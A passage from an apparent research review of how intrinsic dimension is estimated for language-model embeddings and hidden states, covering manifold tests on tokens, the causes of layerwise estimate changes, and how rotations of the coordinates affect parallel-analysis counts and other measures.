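The rejections cover only about one token in a thousand. One is enough to refute the hypothesis that the whole vocabulary lies on a smooth surface, but so few would have little effect on an average ID. The other tokens do not confirm the hypothesis, since a test can miss an irregularity. The variation in dimension is a bigger problem for ID estimates. In GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens had a dimension of 20 or less at smaller radii, and another quarter had 531 or more. The median fell from 389 at smaller radii to 14 at larger ones, so the estimate depends heavily on the radius.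 Llemma's median of 4,096 equals its ambient dimension, so it looks more like the method's upper limit than a measurement.

The test can reject a smooth surface, because the slope can change if the radius is large enough for the surface to curve back on itself. Robinson and colleagues set the largest radius by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. If they set it too high, some rejections reflect strong curvature rather than a break in the surface, though strong curvature also makes ID hard to estimate.

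Most studies of uncertainty use hidden states rather than input embeddings. Mabrok accepts the result for embeddings but argues that later layers organise the hidden states onto a smooth manifold, citing ID estimates of 1% to 3% of the ambient dimension. Those estimates are weak evidence for smoothness, because an estimator returns a number for any cloud of points, including one made of separate clusters. Robinson and colleagues argue that context cannot reliably remove irregularities in the embeddings. They prove that, under certain conditions, these irregularities carry through a typical transformer to its output. They did not test whether prompts with irregular tokens produce less stable answers.

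### What makes the estimates rise

If the estimates don't measure exact dimension, something else must explain why they rise and fall so consistently. Schulte and Rügamer examined several possible explanations in the three language models.

They first looked at the distances themselves. In the early layers, the average distances to the first and 64th neighbours grew by about the same amount, which brought their ratio closer to 1 and raised the estimate. In later layers, the farther distances grew slightly faster, and the estimate fell.

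This describes how the estimate changes, but it does not show that the change is spurious, because a real increase in the number of directions would also bring the ratios closer to 1. Suppose information about each text adds a component to its last token's activation, independent of the components added for the other texts. Every squared distance then grows by a similar amount, and the cloud does vary in more directions than before.

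The next candidate was the length of the hidden states, which grew across the layers much as the neighbour distances did. Schulte and Rügamer consider this expansion the likely cause of the growing distances. However, length alone cannot explain the estimates. Uniform growth leaves the ratios of distances unchanged, so the expansion must be uneven to affect ID. The lengths also kept growing in later layers, where the estimates fell. In the convolutional image networks, the estimates rose in the early layers although the lengths mostly shrank.

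Two other possible causes did not explain the change between layers. The ambient dimension was 4,096 at every layer, and the average cosine similarity between last tokens stayed at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia until the final layer.

Von Neumann entropy matched the GRIDE estimates most closely, with both rising in the early layers and falling in later ones. Schulte and Rügamer found the same resemblance in image networks. They suggest that ID estimates of neural networks mainly reflect how evenly variance spreads over linear directions, which is what this entropy measures.

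That reading of the layer curves is reasonable, but any two curves that rise and then fall will look alike, whatever their causes. Changing the input is a stronger test, and linear and neighbour-based measures can respond to it differently. Lee and colleagues' shuffling raised linear dimension but lowered the TwoNN estimate. Skean and colleagues' results for Pythia show that the layer curves can also differ within single prompts. A neighbour-based estimate must therefore depend on something besides linear spread. Lee and colleagues used a linear measure other than von Neumann entropy, so computing that entropy for the shuffled and unshuffled corpora would test the proposed link more directly.

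### Comparing inputs instead of layers

The theorem compares one layer with the next, while the hypothesis about uncertainty compares two sets of inputs at the same layer. The theorem allows shuffled text to have a higher or lower dimension than ordinary text at layer 15, so the experiments on uncertain inputs do not conflict with it, even for clouds to which it applies.

The analysis of neighbour distances is more relevant to comparisons between inputs, because an estimate that responds to uneven expansion between layers can also respond to it between inputs. For example, Yin and colleagues found higher intrinsic dimension (ID) for wrong answers, which could reflect greater scatter. Whether scatter counts as more directions depends on the scale at which ID is estimated.

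A study can narrow down why ID differs between sets of inputs by reporting ID at several scales, along with each set's neighbour distances, vector lengths and von Neumann entropy. If the difference persists from the second neighbour to the 64th, and after rescaling every vector to the same length, local noise and unequal lengths become less likely causes. Vocabulary and the mixture of text types would still need separate controls.

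### Measures that depend on the choice of coordinates

Some measures have a further problem even when they describe a cloud exactly, because the coordinates of a hidden state are partly arbitrary. For example, rotating the space can turn the hidden state (3, 4) into (5, 0), and applying the same rotation to the weights that use it leaves every output unchanged.

In *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, Karasan (2026) applied such rotations to five small models from the Qwen, SmolLM and Pythia families and counted the principal components chosen by parallel analysis. This method keeps a component only if its variance exceeds what shuffled data would produce. The shuffling rearranges each coordinate's values independently among the tokens, which breaks the correlations between coordinates.

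A rotation does not change the variance of the principal components, but it does change the shuffled data. If a cloud of points lies along a coordinate axis, shuffling that coordinate only reorders the points, so the variance stays the same and the method keeps no components. If the same line runs diagonally across three coordinates, shuffling moves points off the line. In Karasan's example, the largest expected variance along any direction then falls to about four-ninths of the original, and with at least 40 points the method keeps one component. The rotation changes the count from 0 to 1 without changing the cloud's shape.

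Real hidden states showed the same effect. Karasan used passages of up to 192 tokens from three question-answering datasets and applied five rotations to each model. In the median comparison, the count changed for 79% of passages, typically by 2 components out of about 39 and at most by 12. Repeating the analysis with new random shuffles but no rotation changed the count for only 6% of passages.

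By default, the method also rescales each coordinate to the same variance, which could have contributed to the changes. When Karasan left out this step, rotation did not change the components' variances, so only the shuffled reference could differ. The count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages.

Small changes in the count had larger effects on the study's judgements of whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer. The study based these judgements on the chosen components, and in the median comparison a rotation reversed 26% of the judgements. New shuffles without a rotation reversed none of 1,200. Two alternative scores that do not depend on the coordinates changed only by rounding error under rotation and detected the evidence about as well, with median AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.71, compared with 0.70 for the original score.

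The original and rotated models compute the same outputs from the same inputs, so any quantity that differs between them must depend on the coordinates the model uses. Such a quantity may still correctly describe one particular set of weights. But if a model uses 39 dimensions for a passage and an identically behaving copy uses 37, the model's behaviour alone does not determine the number of dimensions.

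Karasan did not test nonlinear ID, and most of the estimators in this research avoid the problem because rotating the hidden states does not change their results. Rotation preserves the distances and angles used to compute the MLE, TwoNN, GRIDE and ESS. It also preserves the eigenvalues and singular values used to compute the participation ratio, von Neumann entropy and the usual effective rank. The number of active features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) stays the same if the SAE's directions rotate with the hidden states.

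Top-k Energy and single-vector effective rank do depend on the coordinates. In the example above, the larger coordinate holds 64% of the energy before the rotation and all of it afterwards. Jin and colleagues' finding that harder questions give more concentrated final states therefore describes those states in the coordinates that training produced. Those coordinates may be meaningful, since training does not treat all axes alike. But a rotated copy of the model could give the same answers without showing the pattern. Repeating the measurement after several random rotations would show how much of the pattern depends on the original axes.
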